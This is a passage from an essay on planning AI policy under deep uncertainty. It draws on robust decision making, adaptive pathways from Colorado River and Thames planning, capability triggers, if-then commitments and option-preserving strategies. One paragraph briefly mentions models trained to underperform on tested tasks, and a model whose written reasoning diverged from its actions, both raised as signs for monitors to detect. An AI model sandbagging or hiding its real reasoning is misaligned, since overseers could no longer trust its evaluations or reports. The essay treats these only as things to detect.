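5. Compare what each course gains and gives up, then go round again if nobody is satisfied.

Suppose the two revisions cost 1 in total, the misuse team catches the harm that the trial would have missed, and early access prevents part of the damage from an attack. The officials then have four courses of action to compare across five possible futures.

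| Course | Harmless | Harmful, trial detects it | Harmless, rival becomes the standard | Harmful, trial misses it | Early attack | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 20 | −5 | 20 | −5 | 18 | 17 |
| Serve, then decide | 16 | 12 | 12 | −9 | −2 | 21 |
| Never publish | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | −2 | 20 |
| Revised service | 15 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 8 | 10 |

The revised service is not the best course in any of the five futures, but it has the best worst case and the smallest largest regret. It falls below 10 only in the attack, where it yields 8. Improving an option did more for the ministry than choosing carefully among the rules. (If somebody put the crash programme back, the revised service's largest regret would be at least 19 and publishing would come first again. So the officials should strike out proposals that nobody would accept before they calculate any regrets.)

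The Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water wholesaler in Southern California, went through these steps with RAND. Its 2005 plan had ignored climate change. Lempert and colleagues recount that analysts tested the plan in 200 futures, and that in about 120 it cost at least 20% more than the best estimate, which the agency defined as failure. Only three of the six uncertain factors mattered, and only when they occurred together: at least 10% less precipitation, at least 3% less water soaking into aquifers, and unexpectedly large effects of climate change on imported water.

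Instead of building more of everything at once, the analysts tried keeping the same first steps, checking the gap between supply and demand every five years, and correcting it whenever it grew too large. That alone cut the failures to about 30. The agency adopted this adaptive version, along with more water recycling and more storage of water from wet years, which left 25 failures. These counts come from RAND's own account of its own model. They show that the plan became less fragile in the model, but they don't show that customers paid less.

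In another case, the US Congress was debating in 2007 whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. The Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office estimated that renewal would cost taxpayers money. Both estimates relied on the assumption that Congress would give nothing to uninsured property owners after a large attack. RAND analysts varied the share of uninsured losses that Congress would cover from 0 to 100%, along with 16 other quantities, and ran thousands of combinations. Renewal saved taxpayers money over most of the range. The result depended mainly on how much Congress would pay and on the likelihood of an attack causing losses above $40 billion. Congress renewed the guarantee. Lempert and colleagues say the analysis contributed significantly to the debate, though Congress might have done the same without it.

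### Planning for the Colorado River

The Colorado River supplies about 40 million people, and nobody knows how much water it will carry in future. A 2012 US Bureau of Reclamation study used the method there. *New Colorado River Basin Study Examines Tremendous Challenges* (Groves, Fischbach and Bloom, 2012) reports that the study found some measures, such as conservation in cities and on farms, helped consistently. The bureau later used the method to plan how to run the river's two largest reservoirs, Lake Powell and Lake Mead, after 2026.

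The Bureau of Reclamation's *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026) explains why the agency stopped using probabilities. The percentage of simulations in which Lake Powell falls too low depends heavily on which simulations are included, and scientists do not agree on how likely different river flows are. Analysts instead combined 400 possible sequences of river flow with three starting levels for the reservoirs. This gave 1,200 futures, running from 2027 to 2060, for each proposed set of rules. They scored each proposal by the share of futures in which it met a goal. One goal was to keep Lake Powell above 3,500 feet in every month, ten feet above the lowest level at which its dam can generate power. They ran more than 100 such analyses covering 17 kinds of effect, from water deliveries to fish and air quality.

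A program then searched for the flow conditions that best predicted failure. Under the Supply Driven proposal, Lake Powell was likely to fall below 3,500 feet if the river averaged less than 11.9 million acre-feet a year over a ten-year drought. (An acre-foot is enough water to cover an acre one foot deep.) The river averaged 11.8 million between 2012 and 2021. Anyone who supported the proposal was therefore relying on the river being wetter than it had recently been, and people could see this without agreeing on a forecast.

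The method also changed which options were considered. In November 2023 the bureau opened a website where anyone could design rules for the reservoirs and test them in thousands of possible futures. Two years later it had 791 registered users, who had created 356 strategies. The bureau reports that the website did much to shape one of the formal proposals and helped three federal agencies set the goals behind another.

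The seven states that share the Colorado River did not reach an agreement. In July, the Bureau of Reclamation completed its environmental impact statement, *Post-2026 Colorado River Reservoir Operations Final EIS* (2026), which gives the lack of consensus after four years of talks as the reason for not adopting long-term rules. In August, the government adopted a ten-year framework with detailed rules for only the first two years (Department of the Interior, *Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations*, 2026). In *Interior advances Colorado River plan with ‘draconian’ cuts for Arizona*, Snider (2026) judged that the July plan divided the fight into smaller pieces without resolving any of the fundamental disputes. Arizona's governor objected that her state might have to take most of the cuts, and California's negotiator wanted the upstream states to share them.

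This case seems to fairly represent what the method can do. The method showed the states the conditions under which each proposal would fail. But the states were mainly fighting over who should get less water, which more simulations would not have settled.

### The case for using it on AI

*Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (Lempert, 2025) argues that some transformation of society is now inevitable and that experts will be surprised along with everyone else. Experts who base their advice on predictions in such conditions can undermine trust and hinder good decisions. Lempert recommends that they use several models, expect to learn, and work out robust solutions with the people affected. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) adds that people can manage uncertainty through the actions they choose instead of waiting for science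 to reduce it.

Lempert is advocating a method he helped to develop, but it fits the AI transition well. The ministry's two officials could argue for years over their probability estimates of 5% and 40%, but they might agree within a week on which conditions would ruin a year-long trial.

No published work seems to apply Robust Decision Making to a real decision about AI, although people who work on AI governance have proposed using it. RAND lists water, energy and coastal resilience as areas where it uses the method. The most likely obstacle is the lack of a good model. The river's planners had a simulation that engineers had used for years, based on measured flows and known reservoir sizes. No comparable model predicts what companies, attackers and governments would do after a developer releases an AI system's weights.

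### Objections and replies

A fair criticism of the method is that it tests only the futures its modellers imagined. Aspen Journalism's *Colorado River experts say some management options don’t go far enough* (2026) reports that when the river proposals came out, some experts and water managers complained that the cuts were not deep enough in some scenarios and that the flow estimates did not allow for scarcity caused by climate change. The bureau had deliberately included flows outside the historical record, and it points out that a finding such as the 11.9 million acre-feet does not depend on any one set of flows being correct.

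That reply works for the failure conditions but less well for the scores, because the modellers in effect assign probabilities when they decide how many futures of each kind to include. Suppose plan A succeeds in every wet future and 20% of dry ones, while plan B succeeds in half of each. If half the simulated futures are dry, A scores 60% and B scores 50%. If two-thirds are dry, A scores 47% and B still scores 50%, so B ranks higher.

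Running a model more times also won't reveal a mechanism that the model lacks, such as the one missed before the Castle Bravo test. Lempert and colleagues reply that they use a model to trace the consequences of a set of assumptions, not as a faithful copy of the world. On that view, even a crude model of AI releases could be useful, because it might expose a flaw in a plan that officials can then check. The model would provide much weaker evidence that a plan is safe.

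The method can also hide value judgments. The ministry counted any result below 10 as a failure, so in the three original futures waiting always succeeds and publishing succeeds in two. If the ministry required at least 15, publishing would still succeed in two, but waiting would succeed in only one. Whoever sets the threshold can therefore decide which course looks robust. The payoffs also combine hospitals' gains and towns' losses into one number, as if one could make up for the other.

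Defenders answer that participants set the goals openly in the first step. The bureau did hold three to six meetings with specialists for each kind of effect it studied, but specialists are not the people who would lose water. The objection applies equally to expected value, because the payoffs depend on the same judgments, so it is not a reason to prefer that rule. The ministry can at least publish its results for several thresholds and list hospitals and towns separately.

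A cautious, robust policy usually gives up some of what the best policy would have achieved, and in some futures it may still not provide safety. The Bureau of Reclamation's draft impact statement, *Post-2026 Colorado River Reservoir Operations DEIS* (2026), acknowledges that even unprecedented cuts might not stabilise the reservoirs in critically dry futures.

The robust choice can also be to act faster. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) compares climate policies across many models of the climate and the economy. It averages over uncertain quantities within each model and applies minimax regret across the models, because experts do not agree on how likely each model is to be right. The most robust policy involves faster emissions cuts. The ministry could combine the rules in the same way, using probabilities where its officials agree on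 them and minimax regret where they don't.

The officials can also check whether caution is worthwhile by asking, as Lempert and colleagues suggest, what they would have to believe to prefer one option to another. Setting the early attack aside, the revised service is worth 15 − 4h − 4k, where *h* is now the total probability of harm, whether or not the trial would detect it. If no rival is coming, publishing is better when *h* is below about 24%. If a rival comes in every harmless future, publishing is better when *h* is below 36%. An official who thinks harm is 5% likely should therefore publish in either case, and one who thinks it is 40% likely should not. An official who thinks it is 30% likely should find out more about the rival before deciding.

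The two officials still disagree, but they only need to agree whether the chance of harm is below 24%, between 24% and 36%, or above 36%. If they can't, they can compare how much the ministry would lose if each choice turned out to be a mistake. Across all five futures, it would lose at most 10 by choosing the revised service and 17 by publishing, so on these invented numbers it should run the revised service.

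## Writing a plan that can change course

The officials chose the revised service using figures that could be out of date within months. A rival might arrive sooner than they expect, or their own misuse team might find a harm that nobody had listed. If they wait until then to decide how to respond, other departments may already depend on the service and some alternatives may be gone. In an *adaptive plan*, the ministry decides in advance what it will measure, which readings will make it change course, and what it must do now to keep that change possible.

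### Mapping the routes

Dutch water planners have a method for writing plans that can change course, described in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013). They first define success in measurable terms, then list the available actions and work out the conditions under which each would stop meeting that definition. The date when this happens, which they call the action's "sell-by date", depends on how the future unfolds. A rough estimate is enough, such as "in about 50 years, and no sooner than 40".

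When an action stops working, planners have to switch to another, so they draw the possible switches in a diagram that resembles a metro map. Each line represents an action and ends where that action stops working. Transfer stations mark where planners can switch from one action to another.

In one example, the current policy starts to miss its targets after four years, and four actions could replace it. A and D would meet the targets for the rest of the century, and C would do so in all but one scenario. B would meet them for only about five years, so anyone who picks it because its first step is cheap will have to pay for a second action within a decade.

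The map also shows which options a decision closes. The Netherlands stores fresh water for dry summers in a large lake, the IJsselmeer. As the sea rises, the Dutch could raise the lake and its dikes so that surplus water still drains out by gravity, or keep the lake at its present level and install much bigger pumps. Both prevent floods, but choosing the pumps rules out storing extra water in a higher lake, which is one of the main ways to cope with drought. An official responsible only for floods could, without noticing, close an option that farmers need.

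The planners then pick a few preferred routes, decide what they must do now to keep those routes open, and fix *triggers*, the measured values at which the plan changes course. Everything else can wait. An invented map for the ministry might look like this:

| Action | Stops working when | What the ministry could switch to |
|---|---|---|
| Small controlled service | A downloadable model catches up, or testers find a harm they cannot block | Anything |
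| Service that other departments build on | The same | Publishing, or closing the service over two years |
| Publishing the weights | Somebody finds a serious flaw in them | Only defences for the people at risk |
| Neither serving nor publishing | Hospitals and researchers need a public model | Anything, while the model team exists |

The first two actions look identical on the first day, and much of the plan's purpose is to keep one from turning into the other unnoticed.

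### The Thames Estuary

The best-known adaptive plan protects London from the sea. The Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates across the river, opened in the 1980s, and its designers meant it to protect the city fully until 2030. Reeder and Ranger's *How do you adapt in an uncertain world?* describes how the Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, planned what should come next without knowing how far the water would rise. The agency first allowed for extreme water levels to rise by up to 4.2 metres by 2100. It later cut this to 2.7 metres, with 90 centimetres the most likely figure.

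An improved version of the present barrier could cope with about 2.3 metres, but the worst case would need a new barrage. Choosing between them immediately would have meant staking up to £9 billion on a forecast. The planners found that they could put off the choice by raising other defences, which would extend the barrier's life. They worked out the latest moment to decide on each package of defences from the water level at which London would need it and the time it would take to build. The cut from 4.2 to 2.7 metres did not change their advice for the near term, which is a good sign that the plan did not depend too heavily on one number.

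One trigger is how often the barrier closes. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), a review of ten years' monitoring, sets the limit at an average of 50 closures a year, because more would leave too little time for maintenance and for ships to pass. The count varies widely from year to year. The barrier closed 50 times in the year to mid-2014 but more than ten times in only two other years, and by 2020 there was no statistically significant increase. If the trigger had been a single year's count, one stormy winter would have started a huge building programme. But waiting until the average reached 50 would leave it too late to raise the walls upstream. The agency therefore uses projected spring high tides to estimate when the average will reach 50, and bases its deadline for raising the walls on that estimate.

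The Environment Agency checks ten indicators, from sea level to public attitudes, every five years and revises the whole Thames Estuary 2100 plan every ten years. Its *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* lists what the first full revision changed.

| Step | 2012 plan | 2023 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Raise defences upstream of the barrier | 2065 | 2050 |
| Raise defences downstream | 2040 | 2040 |
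| Time allowed for planning the downstream work | 5 years | 10 to 15 years |
| Decide what will replace or upgrade the barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
| Have it working | 2070 | 2070 |

Rising seas explain only part of this. The agency had also underestimated its own lead time, and that mattered as much as anything it learned about the climate. The monitoring review had predicted that the upstream date would move, because the agency had adopted a higher projection of sea level and a higher starting point for spring tides. But the decision about the barrier is now due ten years earlier, even though the new defences are still due in 2070, because the agency now allows thirty years for planning, approval and construction instead of twenty.

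The revision also reopened some options. The 2012 plan had favoured two ways of replacing or upgrading the barrier. A new economic study then found that the candidates differed less in costs and benefits than the agency had thought, so the agency kept all of them open until 2040.

Keeping a riverside field empty is cheap, but once somebody has built flats on it, the option of putting a new barrier there may be lost. The 2012 plan therefore earmarked land for future defences. Bloemen, Reeder and colleagues (2017) observe in *Lessons learned from applying adaptation pathways in flood risk management* that this takes political willpower when developers want the same land. Under the Environment Agency's *What needs to be done across the estuary (outcomes)*, landowners can put such land to suitable use in the meantime. The option is less secure than the earmarking suggests, because the detailed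 plan for securing the land is due only by 2030, eighteen years later.

It is hard to say whether the method works. Haasnoot and colleagues quote earlier researchers who pointed out that short-term actions can't prove the worth of a planning method unless somebody runs a competing plan alongside it. Bloemen and colleagues, who helped run the British and Dutch programmes, credit the method with keeping decisions moving and winning political support for long-term options. In a survey of 645 people at a Dutch congress in 2013, 47% approved of how the national programme used pathways, and 15% felt unable to judge.

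The Dutch experience also shows where triggers are difficult to set. Planners suspended work on triggers for fresh water because the policy goals were too vague to tell when a measure would stop meeting them. For river floods, natural variation is so large that a change in the climate could take three or four decades to show up in the data. The Dutch need no trigger on the coast, because they protect beaches by adding sand and can adjust the amount each year. The ministry can likewise adjust the number of users on its service without setting a trigger.

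### Setting a trigger from lead time

At Southend, near the mouth of the Thames, the sea has recently risen by 3.6 millimetres a year. At that rate, a trigger set about 11 centimetres below the danger level gives thirty years' warning. Many measures of AI capability grow by doubling, so a trigger for them must be set much further below the danger level to give the same warning.

Let D be the level at which a capability becomes dangerous, T the time the measure takes to double, and L the lead time of the response. The response has to start while the measure still has L/T doublings to go, so

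trigger = D × 2^(−L/T).

If the measure doubles every four months and the response takes twelve, the measure will double three times before the response is complete, so the trigger must be set at one eighth of D. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can carry out an attack that would take an expert 80 hours. The ministry then has to act when models can carry out attacks that would take an expert 10 hours. The danger will still look remote at that point, so people will probably resist.

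Now suppose the doubling time falls to two months. The same three doublings take six months, so the trigger gives only half the warning the ministry needs. The response takes effect six months late, by which time the measure has doubled three more times, to eight times the danger level. The trigger should have been at D/64. A planner can't dismiss this case, given the breaks in trend described earlier.

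The trigger needs to be lower still to account for delays and errors in measurement. If the ministry measures only once a quarter, the time horizon can cross the trigger up to three months before anyone notices. The effective lead time is then fifteen months, which puts the trigger at about D/13 if the time horizon doubles every four months. METR's time horizons could also be off by a factor of 2.3, and allowing for that as well lowers the trigger to about D/31.

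A trigger that low will cause false alarms, and the measure may have passed it already. The ministry can do better by shortening its lead time. Only the ratio L/T matters, so halving the lead time fully offsets a halved doubling time. If officials cut the lead time from twelve months to six by hiring the staff and drafting the orders beforehand, a trigger at D/8 still works when the measure doubles every two months.

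They can also state the trigger as time remaining instead of a level. If M is the current reading, the time left is T × log₂(D/M), and the ministry acts when this falls to L. When the reading is one twentieth of the danger level, the ministry has about 17 months left if the reading doubles every four months, but under nine if it doubles every two. The Thames plan works similarly, in that the agency keeps the wall heights fixed and moves the dates. But somebody has to estimate T from a few noisy readings, and a person who wants to delay can usually find a period with slower growth. The plan should therefore fix the method of estimation too, for example by using the shorter of the doubling times over the past six months and the past two years.

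Some responses take too long to prepare to wait for a trigger. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, point out that recruiting scarce experts, setting up secure testing and designing flexible legal powers takes years. If preparation takes three years and the measure doubles every four months, the trigger has to be set at 1/512 of the danger level. In practice that means starting now, which is part of their case for building the state's capacity before anyone knows what it will have to regulate.

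### If-then commitments on AI

An *if-then commitment* is a promise to take a particular action if a particular condition comes true. People can agree on the promise even if they disagree about whether the condition will come true, which makes it useful to the ministry's two officials with their estimates of 5% and 40%. For example, under the European Union's AI Act, a developer whose general-purpose model took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train must notify the European Commission within two weeks and has extra duties to assess and reduce the risks.

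Companies have made such promises voluntarily. By 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required stronger security and tighter controls on misuse once a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In May 2025 the company applied these measures to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model met this condition, though it had not established that it did.

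So far the trigger had worked. Anthropic had erred on the side of caution by treating it as met, and had responded. But about a week earlier, it had narrowed the security standard so that it no longer had to protect the weights from sophisticated insiders, which made the response somewhat weaker than it had first promised. In February 2026 it replaced the whole policy with a version that dropped its promise to pause training whenever its safeguards were not ready, arguing in part that stopping alone while competitors carried on would not make the world safer.

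The argument about competitors is serious, and a company should be able to revise a policy it wrote when it knew less. But the problem was foreseeable in 2023. A promise that depends on what rivals do should state that condition from the start, so that others know how much to rely on it.

### The $100 million threshold

A trigger can also measure the wrong thing. California's bill SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required safety plans from developers of models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. There were good reasons to choose these thresholds, since developers can estimate both numbers before training starts, the thresholds would have exempted small companies, and new dangers seemed likely to appear first in the most expensive models. But Newsom objected that smaller models might be just as dangerous.

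Three months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, which rivalled leading American models on many benchmarks. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million. That figure excludes earlier research and experiments, but the true cost could have been ten times as high and still been below the threshold.

The cost of reaching any given capability keeps falling. If it fell by, say, a factor of three each year, a capability that cost $100 million would cost under $4 million three years later. A trigger set at a fixed sum would therefore catch the first developers to reach a dangerous capability but miss those who follow, who will be more numerous and perhaps less careful. Such a trigger is acceptable for early warning, but not for covering every dangerous model.

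The bill's drafters knew that their numbers would become outdated, so from 2027 a state agency could have changed the number of operations. But a model also had to cost more than $100 million to train, and the agency could not have lowered that figure, which would only have risen with inflation. It therefore could not have extended the bill to cheaper models. The European law is better designed in this respect, because the Commission can change the 10^25 figure and can also designate a model that falls below it. Under SB 53, which California passed in 2025, a state department has to review the definitions every year from 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature.

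Letting an agency update a law's definitions also carries a risk. Winter and Bullock cite the Audio Home Recording Act, a 1992 US law on home taping that the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost at once. An agency that could change the act's definitions might have rescued it, or might have extended a badly conceived law to every computer in the country. A reasonable division is for the legislature to set the purpose, such as covering any model that could seriously help someone attack a hospital. The agency then chooses the measure and publishes its reasons, and the legislature has a few months to overrule it.

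### Expiry dates

When a rule has an expiry date, the people who want to keep it have to win a vote, instead of the people who want to end it. This is valuable when a rule is partly a guess, since regulation tends to be harder to change than people expect, as Winter and Bullock warn. But opponents can end a useful rule just by delaying the vote, and companies may not invest in complying with a rule that could soon disappear.

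An expiry date does not ensure that a measure will end. Congress created the federal guarantee for terrorism insurance in 2002 to last three years, then renewed it in 2005, 2007, 2015 and 2019, most recently until the end of 2027. Each renewal may have been right (RAND's analysis supported the one in 2007), but the insurance market has now relied on a temporary measure for more than two decades.

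The ministry can make its own date more credible by deciding in advance what will happen then. For example, the service could close after twelve months unless the minister publishes the trial results and gives reasons for continuing. A refusal can also be temporary. "We will not publish before 1 June" gives hospitals a date to plan around and closes far fewer options than "we will never publish".

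### How such plans fail, and the early signs

People can change a measurement without changing the danger it tracks. The Thames Barrier closes more often than under its original procedures because it is also used to reduce river flooding in west London, according to the Environment Agency's *West London Communities Information Page* (2023). The agency intends to stop using it for smaller river floods by 2035, which will lower the number of closures even though the sea level has not fallen. That is legitimate, since every closure wears the barrier out. But a developer can also lower a reading without reducing the danger, by splitting up a training run or training a model to do badly on the tested tasks.

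An early sign of gaming is often a cluster of results just below the threshold. If ten models scored close to the threshold and each was equally likely to land on either side, nine or more would land below it only about 1% of the time. Another warning sign is a gap between two measures that used to move together, like the gap between what Google's model wrote in its reasoning and what it did.

Under pressure, people may also reinterpret the trigger, so the ministry can watch for proposals to redefine it just as the reading gets close. It can log every change to the plan, with that day's reading and whether the change made the trigger stricter or looser. The Thames agency also moved its dates, but in a scheduled review and on published evidence, and every deadline it moved became earlier. One safeguard is to let stricter triggers take effect at once and looser ones only after a delay longer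 than the lead time of the response, so that nobody can loosen a trigger to avoid a response that is already due.

Sometimes the trigger is met and nobody has the authority to act. The Environment Agency maintains only 12% of the estuary's fixed defences (39% by length), and outside the stretch covered by an act of 1879 it has no express power to make other owners do repairs. The plan's advisory group asked the government to give the plan long-term funding and legal force in planning decisions, according to UK Climate Risk's *TE2100 Advisory Group*. The early signs are that deadlines for preparatory work slip and the budget has no line for the response. A drill will expose the problem sooner. The ministry can announce that a trigger has been met and time how long it takes for somebody to order the service to stop. If that takes three weeks of meetings, the lead time is three weeks longer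 than the plan assumed.

Other people's plans show when a temporary arrangement is becoming permanent. Departments sign three-year contracts that depend on a one-year service, or nobody sets aside money to close it. The ministry can ask each department what it will do on the day after the service ends. If several have no answer, the service is already hard to close, whatever its expiry date.

### The ministry's plan

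With all numbers invented as before, the plan fits in a paragraph:

The ministry will run a controlled service for twelve months, starting with 100 users and growing to 10,000, with early access for hospital and town security staff. Every month, outside testers will compare the ministry's model with the best downloadable one. When the downloadable model's time horizon reaches 45% of the ministry model's, officials will spend three months preparing a careful release, and the minister will then decide whether to publish the weights. If the misuse team finds a serious harm that it cannot block, the head of testing will suspend the service the same day without needing approval, and the weights will stay unpublished until repeat testing shows that the problem is solved. The ministry will switch the service off for one weekend a quarter, and if anything essential stops working, no new department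 may join until there is a substitute for the service in that role. Whatever happens to the service, the ministry will keep its model team, the early versions of the model, and enough money to close the service down. Permission to run the service ends after twelve months, and the minister may renew it once, for six months, after publishing the results and the reasons for renewal. Officials may make any trigger stricter immediately, but a change that loosens one takes effect only after six months.

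The trigger is set at 45% to give the ministry four months' warning, because preparing a release takes three months and a monthly test can be up to a month late. If open models' time horizons grow tenfold a year, they take just over four months to get from 45% of the ministry's level to 100%. If they double every seven months, they take about eight. Open models start at a quarter of the ministry's level, so at the faster pace they will reach 45% after only three months, and officials should have the release work planned before the service opens.

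The head of testing can suspend the service without the minister's approval, because the minister can restart it the next day. The minister must approve publication because nobody can undo it.

The plan is weakest against a sudden jump. Models improve in separate releases, so a single release could take the best downloadable model from 30% of the ministry's level to 110% overnight. A trigger set anywhere between those figures would give no warning. The ministry would have lost the chance to publish first, and would have to ask whether its own weights still offered hospitals and researchers anything the rival's did not.

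## Strategies for keeping society's options open, and the case against them

The ministry can keep its own model team and its own early copies of the model, but it cannot decide how fast other countries build superintelligence or whether a future parliament will employ anyone who understands it. Several writers have proposed ways for governments, alone or together, to stop the AI transition from closing options that people will later want. The proposals differ in which options they protect and for whom.

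### What each proposal would keep open

The most ambitious strategy is the *long reflection*, which MacAskill and Toby Ord have promoted. Humanity would reach a stable state, safe from calamity, then debate what makes a good life and what kind of society would flourish most. That would keep nearly every long-run future open, for people not yet born as well as for us. But the debate matters only if nobody settles the question first, by force or through an irreversible project, so somebody would have to restrain the people who refuse to wait. It is also unclear who would declare the debate finished.

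In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill treats the long reflection as one version of a viatopia, an intermediate stage from which society is likely to reach one of the best possible futures, even if nobody yet knows what that future looks like. He compares it to a teenager who doesn't know what career they want but knows that a good education will leave more careers open.

MacAskill contrasts this with two other approaches. Utopians design an ideal society and aim for it, but every generation's ideal has contained things that its descendants found abhorrent. Piecemeal reformers, whose approach the philosopher Karl Popper defended, solve the most urgent problem and then the next, much as Collingridge recommended. MacAskill thinks this is not enough when many huge problems arrive at once, because people need a way to make decisions such as whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow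 it down to become wiser and safer first.

MacAskill describes a viatopia using John Rawls's idea of *primary goods*, which are things that rational people want whatever else they want. The equivalents for a society might include material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war, and a very low risk of catastrophe. A viatopia would also keep a wide variety of futures possible, help better arguments win over time, and be stable enough that nobody could easily overturn these arrangements.

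Requiring stability is a mild form of lock-in, since it fixes some of the rules for choosing a destination in order to keep the destination open. The list also includes no rule for what to do when abundance and safety conflict, and MacAskill made the same complaint about piecemeal reform. He calls the list provisional and leaves the concrete version to later essays.

*Radical optionality*, the strategy that Winter and Bullock propose, is much more specific. It rests on four assumptions: 

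1. AI might, within ten years, transform society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, or how best to govern them.
3. A technology with such military importance will inevitably need some government oversight.
4. Governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight.

Winter and Bullock conclude that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now and spend almost without limit on being able to regulate well later. Their main measures are:

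- *Information.* Companies would report test results and security measures to a government office, publish what is less sensitive, and eventually submit to audits. An abandoned American rule would have required about five companies to send one email every few months.
- *Whistleblowers.* The law would protect employees who report a serious danger even if nobody has broken a law. California's SB 53 protects only some staff, those whose work concerns catastrophic risks.
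- *Testing and security.* Governments would fund their own testing institutes, encourage independent ones, and set standards for protecting model weights. If a foreign power has already stolen the weights, delaying a release achieves little.
- *Staff.* Governments would recruit more experts than they currently need, perhaps with a reserve corps from industry to call on in an emergency. Britain gives its AI Security Institute roughly ten times the funding of its American counterpart, and Winter and Bullock consider even that far too little.
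- *State laws.* Congress would not bar American states from regulating AI until it had decided on a federal approach. A moratorium proposed in 2025 would have done so for up to ten years, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Since Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023, it would probably have been slow to correct a mistake.

Taxpayers bear most of the cost. Winter and Bullock argue that a measure is worthwhile even if there is a 95% chance that the money is wasted. If a programme costs £1 billion and has a 5% chance of helping, it breaks even when the help would be worth £20 billion, which is small compared with what is at stake in an industrial revolution. But the same calculation would justify almost any programme, and people already tend to overpay for options they can see disappearing. The argument works only for programmes with little chance of doing harm.

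A *pause* would keep open the choice of whether and when to build superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares three kinds in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). A developer with a lead over its rivals can use that lead to take extra precautions. This needs no enforcement, but it ends when a rival catches up, and at present any lead is a few months at most. A government moratorium can last longer but may exempt the armed forces, and so push development into military hands. An international ban with strict verification leaves nowhere for development to continue, which makes it the most effective kind but also the most likely to become permanent. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the best-known advocates of a ban, want a treaty of unlimited duration, although Bostrom notes that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually.

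In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, published by RAND, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter the military capabilities that AI gives its adversaries. Their strategy involves neither winning the race to AGI nor slowing it. They draw on what stabilised the Cold War's nuclear rivalry. A country whose submarines would survive a surprise attack had less reason to fire first, and a country that could ride out a rival's breakthrough in AI would similarly have less reason to panic.

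| Proposal | What stays open | For whom | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long reflection | Nearly every long-run future | Everyone, including people not yet born | People put off irreversible projects, with no set end |
| Viatopia | The choice of destination | Everyone who takes part in choosing | Some arrangements become hard to overturn |
| Radical optionality | The power to regulate well later | Democratic governments | Public money |
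| Pause | Whether and when to build superintelligence | Everyone, if all countries comply | Later benefits, and enforcement |
| Rideout | A calm response to a rival's breakthrough | The United States first | Spending on defences, while the race continues |

### Options in the hands of successors

Keeping an option open helps only if the people who hold it later use it well. Quasi-option value is never negative for a single decision-maker, but it can be negative when the option passes to somebody else.

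In the ministry's original calculation, waiting a year was worth 14.8 if the minister then acted on what the trial had found. Suppose an election brings in a minister who will publish whatever the result. Waiting is then worth only 8.5, less than the 12.5 from publishing at once. If *u* is the chance that the next minister respects the evidence, the present one should wait only if

14.8u + 8.5(1 − u) > 12.5,

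which requires *u* to be above about 63%.

Defenders of viatopia can reply that several of their conditions already address this, because they concern how well people reflect and debate. DiGiovanni would answer that efforts to make successors wiser have side effects that nobody can add up on a cosmic scale. Defenders can also point out that today's officials may misuse an option too, and know less than their successors. This argument is persuasive for options that nobody is tempted to misuse, such as stored copies of old models, which are useful mainly to people who want to study them. It is less persuasive for emergency powers, because the people who most want them may be the most likely to abuse them.

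### One country's options against another's

When the United States prevents the theft of a model's weights, it keeps its own option of delaying release and denies other governments the model. Defences can also preserve one country's options while limiting another's. If one country becomes able to survive any attack, its rival may fear that the protected country now feels safe enough to attack.

In *The Strategist's Dilemma*, Cibralic (2026) argues that national leaders have special duties to their own citizens, but also a duty to prevent grave harm to anyone, whatever their nationality. Cibralic treats catastrophic and irreversible risk as a limit on which strategies are permissible, rather than balancing the two duties, and lets leaders favour their own citizens only within that limit. A government could therefore keep a useful model for its own hospitals, but it could not risk a pandemic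 abroad to protect its lead. This limit gives a clear answer in extreme cases, but it doesn't require the government to share the model with foreign hospitals, and rival governments would probably disagree about which risks are catastrophic.

A rival may also commit first. RAND's December 2025 newsletter describes a study of whether the United States and China face a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, but both would do better if both waited. The danger of the race can change whether they do. In an invented example, each country gets 3 if both wait and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Any race also has a probability *p* of a catastrophe that lowers each country's payoff by 10.

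If *p* is zero, each country should race. If *p* is 20%, racing alone is worth 4 − 2 = 2, which is less than the 3 from waiting together, so neither country wants to be the first to race. But if the other country is racing anyway, the catastrophe may happen regardless, and joining in is still better by 1. Let *q* be the chance that the other country waits. Waiting is then the better choice if

p × q > 0.1.

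At a *p* of 20%, each country will wait only if it is more than 50% confident that the other is waiting. A government will race if it does not believe in the danger, or if it does but does not trust the other to wait.

Some proposals try to raise *q*. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threatening preventive war. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord argues that a ban on superintelligence and a treaty on it between the United States and China are both possible. The Rideout strategy would instead reduce the disadvantage of waiting while the other side races. If resilience halves that disadvantage from 1 to 0.5, a country needs only 33% confidence in its rival at the same *p*. The strategy could therefore make restraint easier to agree on, even though it does not require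 anyone to slow down. It would not prevent the catastrophe if the danger came from the technology rather than the rival.

### What delay costs

About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might produce treatments for disease and ageing that would save many of them. In his paper, Bostrom asks how long people should wait for safer AI if they count only the interests of people already alive.

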